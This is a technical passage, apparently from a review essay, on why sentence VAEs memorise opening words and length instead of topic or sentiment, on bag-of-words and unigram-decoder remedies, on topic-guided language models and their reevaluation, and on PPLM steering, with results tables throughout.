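However, much of that information is lost in generation. In their agreement test, Bosc and Vincent trained a classifier on the original texts, applied it to the reconstructions, and compared its predictions with the labels of the originals. For the pretrained VAE, the F1 was 81.7 on Yelp and 80.2 on AGNews, but only 24.5 on Amazon and 23.8 on Yahoo. The decoded text kept the label mainly in the datasets where the opening words already reveal it.

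### What the encoder computes and what the decoder receives

Testing a code's means instead of its samples can also overestimate what the code stores, as with the collapsed Yelp model described earlier. That model was one of a pair that Bosc and Vincent trained with the ordinary objective and no free bits. They fitted the classifiers on 5,000 labelled reviews per class.

| Encoder | KL, in nats | F1 from the means μ | F1 from samples z |
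|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.0001 | 64.7 | 49.5 |
| Autoencoder pretraining | 0.0002 | 81.5 | 49.6 |

The high score comes largely from pretraining, when the encoder learned to store a lot about the text. Training with the KL term then shrank the means almost to zero but didn't fully erase their pattern. At a rate of 0.0002 nats, any classifier that uses sampled codes can reach an accuracy of at most about 51% when the two labels are equally common.

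Bosc and Vincent found that the code released by Li, He and colleagues classifies means, so the 83.8% accuracy reported for their pretraining method doesn't establish how much sentiment reached the decoder. Means are still a reasonable choice for someone who only wants features for a classifier. Long, Cao and Cheung used both the means and the variances.

### Why memorised openings don't give control

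A latent code that stores the opening words or the length controls only what users can already set without it. Bosc and Vincent add that if the code contains the first words, the model generates text as an ordinary language model does, producing an opening and then a continuation that depends on it. The sentiment of the continuation is then as uncertain as it would be without the code. Even when the opening predicts the sentiment, users can control it only by fixing the first words, so favourable reviews generated from the same code tend to start the same way.

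Sentence VAEs are still in use, now often with Transformers instead of LSTMs. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes their code as containing all the essential information for generating a sentence, because the decoder can start from the code and a marker for the beginning of the text. That ability is weak evidence of what the code contains, since a decoder can start equally well from a code that contains three opening words, or from pure noise.

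### Why a higher rate is not a simple cure

A larger allowance leaves nats for information beyond the opening and the length, but it also has a drawback, which Prokhorov, Shareghi and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders*. They replaced the KL term with |KL − C|, which holds the rate close to a chosen value C, and trained VAEs on children's books, Wikipedia and web text at 3, 15 and 100 nats.

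Reconstruction improved steadily with the rate, but new text generated from codes drawn from the prior did not. At 3 nats the sentences were plausible but repetitive, and different codes often produced the same sentence. At 100 nats they were varied but incoherent, for example "one door what made the pain called for her first ear". Prokhorov and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between training and generation is the cause. At high rates the codes of the training texts lie farther from the prior, so the decoder has had little training on the codes it receives when generating new text.

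They also trained a new language model on the generated sentences and tested it on real ones. For children's books, with words sampled from the more probable part of the distribution, its loss barely rose between 3 nats (70.4) and 15 (70.7), but reached 75.1 at 100. Pelsmaeker and Aziz likewise found on the Penn Treebank that perplexity got worse quickly only beyond about 20 nats, and that more flexible priors did not change this threshold. The rate can therefore go somewhat above the 2 to 8 nats that Bosc and Vincent tested before either measure gets much worse.

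Models differ in how much of this capacity they use for global attributes. In *The Neglected Sibling*, Zhang, Buntine and Shareghi (2021) used the same agreement test at higher rates to compare an ordinary VAE with one whose encoder outputs a single variance for all components of the code, which pushes the model to use either every component or none. The figures for Yahoo questions are the classifier's F1 on the reconstructions as a percentage of its F1 on the original texts.

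| Rate, in nats | Ordinary VAE | Single variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 51.1 | 64.9 |

More capacity preserved more of the topic, so Bosc and Vincent's pessimistic conclusion may not hold at every rate. But the ordinary VAE needed 15 nats, more than six times the entropy of the ten topics, to keep about a third of the classifier's score. At the same rate, the single-variance model kept more than half, so capacity alone does not determine what the code stores. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, however, the ordinary VAE did better at 5 nats, scoring 53.8 against 46.6. Zhang and colleagues did not break their results down by position, and a reconstruction that repeats a revealing first word would also score well in this test.

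### What might cause memorisation

The encoder may be one reason a latent code stores individual words instead of a summary of the whole text. Bosc and Vincent found that an LSTM encoder can use components of the code to store words from particular positions, even with max pooling, which draws on all the hidden states. On Yelp, 70 of the 512 components reached their maximum at the same position in 80% of the reviews, 68 of them at the first word and 2 at the second. On Amazon there were 78 such components, again all at the first two words. The encoder probably keeps track of position by counting words, and since the decoder is also an LSTM, it can count too and retrieve each word at the right moment.

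The training task may also make copying too easy, because the encoder sees every word that the decoder has to reproduce. Models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words, can't copy the answer from their input. Bosc and Vincent suggest combining this kind of training with a VAE. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) does something similar on a small scale. Its autoencoder compresses four tokens at a time into a vector, and during training it hides 15% of the input tokens so that the vector has to reflect the tokens' context as well as their identity. Four tokens are too few to have a topic, so this doesn't show whether the idea would work for whole texts.

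Bosc and Vincent's main conjecture is that the encoder learns to store the first words early in training. The decoder has no context for the first word and very little for the second, so its loss is highest there. These positions therefore contribute a disproportionate share of the gradient, which trains the encoder to store those words. Kim and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.51 between a token's saliency and its log-probability, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the model relies on the code where prediction is hard. The end marker is an exception, since its saliency was high even though its average loss was only 1.61 nats, compared with 4.10 for all tokens. Perhaps length is worth storing because the decoder has to allow for the end of the text at every position, so knowing the length reduces the loss slightly at many positions.

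If the conjecture is right, the bias towards the opening arises because the decoder writes from left to right, which makes the first words the hardest to predict in every text. Using a decoder that predicted each word without seeing any of the others would remove this cause of the bias.

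## Do word-count objectives or a frozen language model make the code more global?

A decoder that predicts each word without seeing any of the others depends entirely on the code. The simplest version is the unigram decoder, which turns the code into one probability distribution over the vocabulary and uses it at every position. For a text of n words, its reconstruction loss is

−log p(x₁|z) − log p(x₂|z) − … − log p(xₙ|z).

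Swapping two words only reorders the terms of the loss. The loss therefore depends only on the text's word counts (its bag of words), and each word matters equally regardless of its position. Information that helps predict many words, such as the topic, lowers the loss on each of them.

The table uses the coin example to illustrate the size of the effect. For strings of ten symbols, it compares how much two codes reduce the reconstruction loss, in nats. One code contains the hidden coin Z, and the other contains only the first symbol. Neither needs more than 0.69 nats.

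| Content of the code | Decoder that sees the preceding symbols | Unigram decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin Z | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| First symbol only | 0.69 | 2.50 |

The two codes are equally useful with an ordinary decoder, but the global one is better by more than a nat with a unigram decoder. With the unigram decoder, both codes also reduce the reconstruction loss by several times the KL they add, which makes posterior collapse much less likely.

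### The neural variational document model

Miao, Yu and Blunsom (2015), in *Neural Variational Inference for Text Processing*, built a VAE of this kind for whole documents. Its encoder receives only the word counts and outputs the means and variances of a Gaussian code z. In the decoder, each word w of the vocabulary has a vector R_w, as long as the code, and a single number b_w. Its probability is

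p(w|z) = exp(z · R_w + b_w) / Σᵥ exp(z · R_v + b_v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The number b_w reflects how common the word is in general, and the product z · R_w raises or lowers its probability for this document. Training maximises the usual ELBO. The model takes the number of words as given, so storing the length in the code brings no benefit.

The components of the code resembled topics. Miao and colleagues trained a model with 50 components on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. They picked five components at random and listed the ten words whose probability each one raises most. One list begins "orbit, lunar, solar, shuttle", and another contains "rsa", "cryptography" and "keys". The component they named Policy is less convincing because its list includes "charles", "austin" and "misc" as well as "bush" and "resolution".

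The model's perplexity on this collection was 836, compared with 1,091 for an older topic model with 50 topics. Both figures are far above those of ordinary language models because neither model uses neighbouring words to predict a word. The document model draws words independently, so it can't form sentences, and a text generator also needs a decoder that produces words in order.

### A bag-of-words loss alongside an ordinary decoder

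Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, trained both kinds of decoder at once. Their VAE generates replies in telephone conversations, and its networks also receive the conversation so far. They kept the recurrent decoder and added a small network that turns the code into a unigram distribution. The training objective becomes

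ELBO + E[Σₜ log p_bow(xₜ|z)],

where p_bow is the unigram distribution. Every word now counts twice, once when the recurrent decoder predicts it from the code and the preceding words, and once when the small network predicts it without them. Even if the recurrent decoder ignores the code, the second term still trains the encoder to put information there.

To test the loss separately, Zhao and colleagues trained VAEs on the Penn Treebank.

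| Training | Reconstruction perplexity | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122.0 | 0.05 |
| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.7 | 7.41 |
| Both | 73.0 | 15.94 |

The loss clearly prevents collapse, even without annealing. But the table doesn't show that the code is global, because reconstruction perplexity leaves out the KL term and information of any kind in the code can lower it. A plot of the codes for test replies showed that they varied with the type of reply (a statement, say, or an "uh-huh") and its length. Zhao and colleagues took this as confirmation that the codes form meaningful groups, though length is a superficial feature.

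When the two decoders are trained together, the recurrent decoder may still push the encoder towards storing the first words. Bosc and Vincent add that one decoder may dominate the other and that joint training requires choosing a weight between the two losses.

### Three ways to change the model

Bosc and Vincent tried three remedies for memorisation, which change the encoder, the decoder or the pretraining.

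The bag-of-words encoder replaces the LSTM that reads the text. Each word has a learned vector, and max pooling combines these vectors into a summary of the text. The summary doesn't depend on word order, so it shouldn't indicate which word came first. The decoder is still an LSTM.

The second remedy is the unigram decoder, a small network with one hidden layer. Combined with a bag-of-words encoder, it again gives the neural variational document model. To get a model that can generate text, Bosc and Vincent train the encoder with the unigram decoder, freeze the encoder, and replace the unigram decoder with a new LSTM decoder trained on the frozen codes. The LSTM decoder can use the information in the codes but can't change what the encoder puts there.

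The last remedy trains an ordinary LSTM language model on the same unlabelled texts, freezes its weights and uses it as the encoder. The encoder averages the model's hidden states over all positions, and the VAE objective trains only the two linear functions that turn this average into means and variances. The hidden states have to contain some long-range information because it helps predict later words, and averaging is meant to retain it. Because the weights are frozen, the VAE objective can't train the language model to store the texts' openings.

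### How well the codes predict the label

The comparison uses the same four collections as before, each with at least 100,000 training texts. Bosc and Vincent trained every model with three random seeds and searched over target rates of 2 and 8 nats and codes of 4 and 16 components. They then trained classifiers on sampled codes with 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 labelled texts per class, using five different subsets for each size, and with all the labels.

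The table gives the F1 scores with all the labels. The two models with autoencoder pretraining are the baselines.

| Encoder | Decoder | Pretraining | AGNews | Amazon | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | LSTM | autoencoder | 83.4 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 67.9 |
| LSTM, max pooling | LSTM | autoencoder | 83.3 | 34.0 | 36.6 | 84.1 |
| LSTM, max pooling | LSTM | none | 34.6 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 78.0 |
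| Bag of words | LSTM | none | 83.1 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 85.0 |
| LSTM, max pooling | unigram | none | 83.9 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Bag of words | unigram | none | 83.1 | 37.9 | 40.1 | 83.3 |
| Frozen language model | LSTM | language model | 83.5 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 84.4 |

(The 67.9 for Yelp is probably a slip, because Bosc and Vincent report 83.5 elsewhere for what appears to be the same model.)

On Amazon and Yahoo, where the opening words reveal little about the label, the bag-of-words encoder and the frozen language model beat the better baseline by 4.5 to 6 points. Scores barely change on AGNews, or on Yelp if we ignore the anomalous score. The memorisation account predicts this for datasets where the opening words reveal the label.

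The four models without pretraining allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the encoder or the decoder uses word order. On Yahoo, removing word order from the encoder alone raises the score from 15.7 to 42.6, and removing it from the decoder alone raises it to 38.9. Removing it from both gives 40.1, so removing it from one side seems to be enough. However, an LSTM encoder that used its last state, trained with a unigram decoder, averaged only 59.3 on AGNews because its training was unstable.

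All these codes still lose a lot of information. The simple word-based classifier, which is given the whole text, scores about 20 points higher than the best code on Yahoo and 9 points higher on Amazon.

Results with five labelled texts per class show how accessible the information is. On AGNews, the bag-of-words encoder scored 72.7, compared with 65.8 and 55.7 for the baselines. Bosc and Vincent's explanation is that a classifier needs only a few examples if the code represents the topic itself, but more if the code memorises the opening, because it then has to learn separately which openings go with which topic. They see the same advantage on Yelp, where the scores were 67.1 against 59.3 and 59.9, but the evidence there is weak because the bag-of-words encoder's standard deviation was about 10 points, mostly from the choice of labelled texts. On Amazon, no code scored above 25.4, compared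 with 20 for guessing.

### What survives in the generated text

For the generation test, Bosc and Vincent fixed the target rate at 8 nats, then encoded and decoded test texts. As before, they measured label agreement and recovery of the first word and length. These are the results for Yahoo.

| Model | Label agreement, F1 | First word recovered | Length recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
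| LSTM, last state, autoencoder pretraining | 23.8 | 56.6% | 17.1% | 48.8 |
| LSTM, max pooling, autoencoder pretraining | 22.9 | 58.7% | 18.4% | 48.6 |
| Bag-of-words encoder | 26.9 | 49.3% | 11.8% | 49.7 |
| Bag-of-words encoder, trained with unigram decoder | 26.8 | 37.6% | 10.6% | 49.8 |
| LSTM encoder, trained with unigram decoder | 27.1 | 37.7% | 11.0% | 50.0 |
| Frozen language model | 26.7 | 51.9% | 16.7% | 48.5 |

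Training with a unigram decoder reduces memorisation the most, and the type of encoder then makes almost no difference. Bosc and Vincent conclude that the decoder influences what the code stores far more than the encoder does. The bag-of-words encoder with an LSTM decoder supports this, because its reconstructions begin with the right word almost half the time even though the encoder receives no word order. Perhaps the words alone are often enough to predict the first word of a question, since "what" and "how" usually come first. Bosc and Vincent also suggest that capital letters could mark the opening, but they didn't test this.

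Reducing memorisation kept only slightly more of the topic in the generated text. With the unigram decoder, first-word recovery fell by 19 points, but label agreement rose by only 3. The code from the bag-of-words encoder and unigram decoder predicts the topic with an F1 of 40.1, and about a third of that score is lost when the new LSTM turns the code into a question. The frozen language model memorises nearly as much as the baselines, yet it matches the other variants on label agreement and has the lowest perplexity in the table, so memorising the opening does not simply trade off against storing the topic.

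The gain was larger on Amazon, where agreement rose to between 33.3 and 35.8, compared with 24.5 and 30.8 for the baselines. On AGNews and Yelp agreement stayed about the same, but the openings became more varied. With unigram training, AGNews reconstructions began with the original first word 13.9% of the time, close to the 12.9% expected from a code that contains only the label. On Yahoo the figures were 37.6% and 11.3%, so a good deal of memorisation remained.

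Some of the reconstructions that Bosc and Vincent chose by hand show the intended behaviour. Given the Yelp review "amazing place", both models trained with a unigram decoder produced "this place is amazing", while the baselines kept the first word and changed the subject to the food or the customer service. But when an Amazon customer called a book "very bad", the same two models wrote that it was a good book with some shortcomings.

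The experiment encodes real texts that already have an attribute and checks whether the text generated from each code keeps it. A user who wants a favourable review has no such text to encode. The results make a reusable setting for "favourable" more plausible, particularly on Amazon, but they don't test control directly, which would require generating text from a chosen attribute.

### What word counts leave out

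Consider the reviews "The ending was good, not boring" and "The ending was boring, not good". They contain the same six words, so a bag-of-words encoder gives them exactly the same code. An LSTM encoder could tell them apart, but training with a unigram decoder gives it no reason to. For any code z, the product of the word probabilities is the same for both reviews, and so is the true posterior

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) × p(x₁|z) × … × p(xₙ|z).

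The best possible encoder would therefore treat them alike. This casts doubt on Bosc and Vincent's suggestion, based on reading samples, that the LSTM encoder trained with a unigram decoder might handle negation better than the bag-of-words encoder. The LSTM encoder's label agreement was barely higher, at 34.1 against 33.3 on Amazon and 80.9 against 80.4 on Yelp. The frozen language model could in principle handle negation better, because its hidden state after "not good" can differ from its state after "good".

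Such pairs are probably rare in short reviews. The simple word-based classifier reaches 96.5 on Yelp, so word counts are almost enough to tell praise from complaint there. Making fine distinctions between star ratings is harder, but the comparison includes no classifier that uses word order, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from order.

A more common problem may be that topic changes word counts more than sentiment does. Suppose that "goalkeeper" makes up 1 in 10,000 words overall but 20 in 10,000 in texts about football. Knowing the topic saves 3.0 nats (ln 20) each time the word appears. If "good" makes up 3 in 1,000 words overall and 4 in 1,000 in favourable reviews, knowing the sentiment saves only 0.29 nats per occurrence. If its rate is limited, a code trained on word counts should therefore tend to record that a review is about a novel before it records whether the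 reviewer liked it.

The results don't divide neatly between topic and sentiment, though. Yahoo has topic labels, yet it was the hardest collection for generation. Bosc and Vincent point out that in a question such as "what is the difference between X and Y?", only X and Y reveal the topic, and these words are often missing from the model's vocabulary. On Amazon, common words such as "horrible" and "good" often indicate the rating. Word counts seem to suit an attribute when many frequent words depend on it, which is more often true of topic in long texts than in one-line questions.

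### Large models that predict a summary of the coming text

Word-count objectives have recently returned in the training of large language models, mainly to improve reasoning and planning. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) adds a second output network, or head, to a model that learns to predict the next token. At each position, this head predicts which tokens will occur within a window of upcoming text, regardless of order. The loss can weight distinctive words more heavily than common ones.

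They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The bag-of-words model with a window of 100 tokens solved 71.4% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark within 16 attempts, compared with 71.6% for a model with no extra head and 67.8% for a model whose extra head predicted just one further token. The long window hurt performance on the easier set of ARC science questions, where the bag-of-words model scored 66.2% and the model with no extra head scored 71.8%.

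Mahajan and colleagues attribute the weakness to words that can't be predicted from the preceding text. In an artificial task made of unrelated parts, the bag-of-words head sped up learning only when there were few parts. They prefer to use the hidden state of a second language model, which reads the text from right to left, as the summary. This state should keep mainly what helps predict the next token. It raised the ARC score to 76.6% but roughly doubled the training compute. For a graph-search task, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) instead gives nearby tokens in the bag of words more weight than distant ones, which restores some of the word order.

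The benchmarks in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* cover science questions, mathematics and programming, and none tests the generation of text with a given sentiment or topic. The method also has no input for specifying either. A VAE's decoder receives the code, but here the model computes the summary from the preceding text, and the summary serves only as a training target. Training on the summary might make the hidden states more global and so easier to steer, but these benchmarks don't measure that.

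In a later comparison, *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with several objectives that predict further ahead, then used probes to read coming tokens from the models' hidden states. The objectives generally made later tokens easier to read but the next token harder to predict. For each unit of improvement on later tokens, the right-to-left summary worsened next-token prediction about a hundred times as much as their best method, which predicts the model's own hidden states a few tokens ahead. The tests cover general language modelling, planning, code and mathematics. A probe for the token four places ahead is also weak evidence of whether a model represents the sentiment of a whole text.

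*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to control because its model uses its predicted summary while generating text. The summary consists of concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to split another model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The new model learns to predict the relevant concepts, compresses them into a vector and inserts that vector after each token's hidden state. With 1.38 billion parameters, it matched ordinary training with 21.5% fewer training tokens. A user can also amplify a concept during generation, which Tack and colleagues demonstrate with a concept for website addresses. That concept is a local pattern, which may be because they choose as training targets the concepts with the most influence on the very next token.

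The most direct test of control in this group uses stories and comes from *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The method copies pieces of each training text to an earlier point in that text and puts them between markers, so it needs no labelled data. At generation time, a user can write a sentence that the story should reach, for example four sentences later. In two comparisons judged on whether the story reached its goal, the method won 89% and 77% of the time, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 13.19 to 13.27. But the user has to write the goal sentence, so this resembles choosing a story's opening words more than setting its sentiment.

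## Can topic be controlled through word frequencies?

Topic affects word counts more than sentiment does, so a distribution over words may be enough to define a topic. Topic-guided language models learn such distributions from unlabelled documents and use them when predicting each word. PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models*, instead steers an already trained language model with a list of words that the user supplies. Both approaches give the user an explicit setting for topic. But a text can contain football vocabulary without being about football, so the setting may control vocabulary without controlling topic.

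### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard way to learn topics from unlabelled documents is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It assumes that a collection has K topics and that each topic k is a probability distribution βₖ over the vocabulary. Each document mixes the topics in its own proportions θ₁, …, θ_K, which sum to 1. To generate a word, LDA draws a topic according to these proportions and then draws a word from that topic, so

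p(w|θ) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + … + θ_Kβ_K(w).

Suppose that "penalty" makes up 2 in 1,000 words in a football topic and 4 in 1,000 in a law topic. Under latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), its expected frequency in a document that is three quarters football and one quarter law is 2.5 in 1,000 words. LDA uses a Dirichlet distribution as the prior over these topic proportions.

Training searches for topics and proportions that make the documents' word counts probable. Words that tend to occur in the same documents end up in the same topic, and a person can then name the topic from its most probable words. LDA ignores word order, so it can't write sentences. It also handles stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") badly, because they occur in every document whatever its topic.

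### A topic term in the logits

Dieng, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *TopicRNN*, left grammar to a recurrent network and gave the topic its own term in the next-word prediction. The model works in four steps:

1. An encoder receives the document's word counts, without the stop words, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over topic vectors θ. This part resembles the neural variational document model.
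2. The recurrent network processes the words so far and computes a hidden state h.
3. From h, the model estimates whether the next word will be a stop word. The indicator l is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.
4. The model gives word i a probability proportional to

exp(vᵢ · h + (1 − l) bᵢ · θ),

where vᵢ and bᵢ are vectors that it has learned for that word.

The product vᵢ · h is the ordinary logit, and bᵢ · θ is a bonus that depends only on the topic vector. If "goalkeeper" has a bonus of 3 and a competing word has none, the odds of "goalkeeper" against that word rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. Stop words get no bonus. A fixed list identifies them during training, and during generation the model averages over whether the next word is a stop word. Dieng and colleagues kept θ out of the hidden state so that the topic vector would account for global meaning and the network for local word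 order.

*A Discrete Variational Recurrent Topic Model without the Reparametrization Trick* (2020) introduces VRTM, which also adds a topic term to the logits but assigns a single topic to each content word, as LDA does. VRTM computes a next-word distribution for each topic and averages them, weighted by the document's topic proportions. TopicRNN instead combines the topics' bonuses before applying the softmax. The difference matters in documents with several topics. The table shows a choice between three words with equal ordinary logits in a document that is half football and half law.

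| Word | Bonus from football | Bonus from law | Probability, TopicRNN | Probability, VRTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| judge | 0 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| penalty | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

TopicRNN prefers the word that suits both topics moderately well, while VRTM more often picks a word typical of one of them.

### A topic vector shared by two models

Lau, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Topically Driven Neural Language Model*, trained a topic model and an LSTM together (the combination is known as TDLM). A small network turns the document into weights for, say, 100 topics, and the weighted average of the topics' vectors gives one vector s. The topic model has to predict the document's words from s alone, as a unigram decoder does. The LSTM receives s as well, through a gate:

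h′ = (1 − g) × h + g × ĥ.

Here h is the LSTM's hidden state, ĥ is a version of it that includes information from s, and g is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model recomputes for each word. The model can therefore learn to use the topic for some words and ignore it for others. When it predicts a sentence, it computes the topic vector s from the rest of the document, because otherwise s could reveal the coming words.

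*Recurrent Hierarchical Topic-Guided RNN for Language Generation* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended this design to three layers of topics, with more general topics in the higher layers. The model, rGBN-RNN, also has a separate topic vector for each sentence, which depends partly on the vector for the previous sentence, so it can represent a document whose topic shifts.

All these models take a topic as input, which an ordinary language model does not. A user can make TDLM's LSTM generate text on a chosen topic by replacing s with that topic's vector.

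### The gains disappear against a fair baseline

The original papers reported large improvements in prediction. On Associated Press articles, Lau and colleagues lowered perplexity from 64.1 for an LSTM to 52.8 with 100 topics, and Guo and colleagues lowered it from 60.1 to 42.7. On the Penn Treebank, TopicRNN had a perplexity of 122.3, compared with 142.1 for a recurrent network of the same size without topics.

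Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, retested the four models under uniform conditions on news articles, film reviews (IMDB), the British National Corpus (BNC) and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Every model computed its topic vector from the preceding words only, and every comparison LSTM saw all the preceding words of the document. They also matched the LSTMs in size to the models' language components and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives perplexities, with each LSTM above the models compared with it.

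| Model | News | IMDB | BNC | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM that sees only the current sentence | 65.0 | 76.8 | 112.9 | 115.3 |
| LSTM | 56.5 | 73.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| TopicRNN | 56.6 | 73.0 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| VRTM | 56.8 | 73.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| LSTM with a gated layer | 53.5 | 68.8 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| TDLM | 53.7 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| LSTM with three layers | 51.9 | 66.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
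| rGBN-RNN | 52.6 | 64.8 | 97.7 | – |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the four models outperforms a plain LSTM. The one exception in their figures is that rGBN-RNN did better on film reviews. But it did much worse on the BNC, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 didn't fall at all during training.

The LSTM in the top row explains most of the earlier success. Lau and colleagues, Guo and colleagues and the VRTM paper all compared their models with an LSTM that reset its hidden state at each sentence, while their own models received information about the rest of the document through the topic vector. In the news column, TDLM appears to gain 11.3 points. Giving the LSTM the earlier sentences accounts for 8.5 points and a gated layer like TDLM's accounts for another 3.0, so the topics contribute nothing. Dieng and colleagues' baseline was similarly limited to a fixed-length window of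 context. Carrying the hidden state over between sentences takes no extra computation, so there was little reason to leave it out.

Some of the earlier evaluations also gave the topic models information from later in the document. Lau and colleagues designed TDLM to model single sentences and computed its topic vector from the text before and after each sentence. Guo and colleagues state that they used only the preceding sentences when testing, but Zheng and colleagues found that the published evaluation code for both rGBN-RNN and VRTM also used later words. VRTM also had a smaller vocabulary than the models it was compared with, which makes prediction easier.

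### Topic information inside a plain LSTM

To find out why the topics didn't help, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict TDLM's topic vector from the hidden state of the plain LSTM. On news articles the probe explained 62% of the variance in the topic vectors. It identified the largest topic 34% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a probe on an LSTM with random weights. Across the four collections its accuracy on the largest topic ranged from 18% to 51%.

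The LSTM had therefore learned a good deal about topic just by predicting words, as the coin example would suggest. But the probe left much of the topic vector unexplained, and it did worse on TopicRNN's vectors. There it scored 21% on news, compared with 7.5% for random weights, and did barely better than random weights on WikiText-2. Zheng and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word doesn't require the exact topic vector.

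They argue that Transformers, which are more powerful than LSTMs, probably capture topic at least as well. Guo and colleagues' own results had already provided some evidence for this. A pretrained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters and no topic model, had a perplexity of 35.8 on the news articles, well below rGBN-RNN's 42.7, although it was also trained on far more text.

### Whether the topics are usable

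Knowing a global attribute such as topic barely lowers a language model's loss, so a model with a topic input would still be an advance if it only matched an LSTM's perplexity but the input controlled the topic of the generated text. Zheng and colleagues didn't test for this control, and they name a systematic study of it as future work.

Topic quality is a more serious obstacle, since a user has to recognise a topic before choosing it. Zheng and colleagues scored each topic by how often its most probable words occur near each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. On news articles, LDA scored 0.125, TDLM 0.176, rGBN-RNN 0.047 and TopicRNN −0.330. VRTM didn't learn distinct topics. TDLM came close to LDA on the BNC as well, but not on film reviews (0.011 against 0.080) or WikiText-2.

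One of TDLM's topics begins with "stolen", "robber", "robbed" and "store", and is easy to name. A TopicRNN topic from the same articles begins with "graham", "turner", "ellis" and "gordon". Dieng and colleagues had shown much better TopicRNN topics from the Penn Treebank, which they said they had drawn at random. One of these included "law", "lawyers" and "judge".

The only direct evidence of control in these papers is the generated text, which nobody rated. Lau and colleagues print three random sentences for each of four topics. All three sentences for a topic about police and gunmen concern shootings, and one for a disease topic reads "he says the disease was transmitted by an infected person". But one of the three for a topic about film awards only calls somebody a "four-time star". These samples suggest some control over the subject of a single sentence, but they don't show whether a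 longer text would stay on topic.

Longer samples are less encouraging. TopicRNN's text about films includes "but the acting surprisingly nothing is very good", and the model was trained only on film reviews, so it would probably have written about films anyway. Guo and colleagues gave rGBN-RNN an article about a bill on student identity cards and describe the resulting paragraph as semantically coherent. The paragraph mentions a House vote, an emergency manager's licence, a plan to ban private school systems and a website at a Californian university. Nearly all of its sentences use the vocabulary of state politics, but they don't share a subject.

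### Steering a finished model with a word list

PPLM avoids the problem of unrecognisable topics by letting the user define the topic. The experiments in *Plug and Play Language Models* used GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and lists of words for seven topics. The Space list has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit", "star" and "space". Such a list is a small amount of human guidance, but the method doesn't require labelled text or further training of the model.

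The method follows from Bayes' rule. If p(x) is the probability of a text under the language model and p(a|x) is the probability that the text has attribute a, then

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) × p(x).

For a topic with words w₁, …, wₖ, PPLM uses the next-word probabilities to define

log p(a|x) = log(p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ)).

This quantity is high when the next word is likely to come from the list, whichever word that is.

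PPLM doesn't raise these probabilities directly. For every earlier token, a Transformer stores vectors called keys and values in each layer, and its predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. PPLM changes these stored activations, written H, before each new token:

1. It runs the model and computes log p(a|x).
2. It computes the gradient g of this quantity with respect to the change ΔH, which shows how to alter the activations so that words from the list become more likely.
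3. It takes a small step in that direction, ΔH ← ΔH + α × g/‖g‖^γ, where α sets the strength of control and γ determines how far the length of the gradient affects the step.
4. After three such steps it runs the model with the altered activations and samples the next token.

When controlling topic, PPLM alters only the activations of the five most recent tokens. It also scales each step by the largest gradient so far, so the steps are smaller where no word from the topic's word list would fit. The aim is to make a listed word appear somewhere in the passage, not at every position.

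Without further restrictions the text would soon degenerate, and PPLM has three safeguards against this. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and the original next-word distributions, added to the objective before the gradient step. The second mixes the two distributions when sampling. It gives each word a probability proportional to

p̃^0.9 × p^0.1,

where p̃ is the altered probability and p the original one. If the altered activations raise a word from 0.001 to 0.1, the mixture lowers it again to about 0.063 before rescaling. Finally, PPLM generates ten texts at a time, discards repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest log p(a|x).

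### What human raters found

The evaluation used 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", and three texts for each combination of opening and topic. Nine annotators compared texts in pairs, judged whether one, both or neither matched the topic, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 |
| GPT-2, best of several texts | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 |
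| Altered activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 |
| Altered activations, best of several texts | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 |

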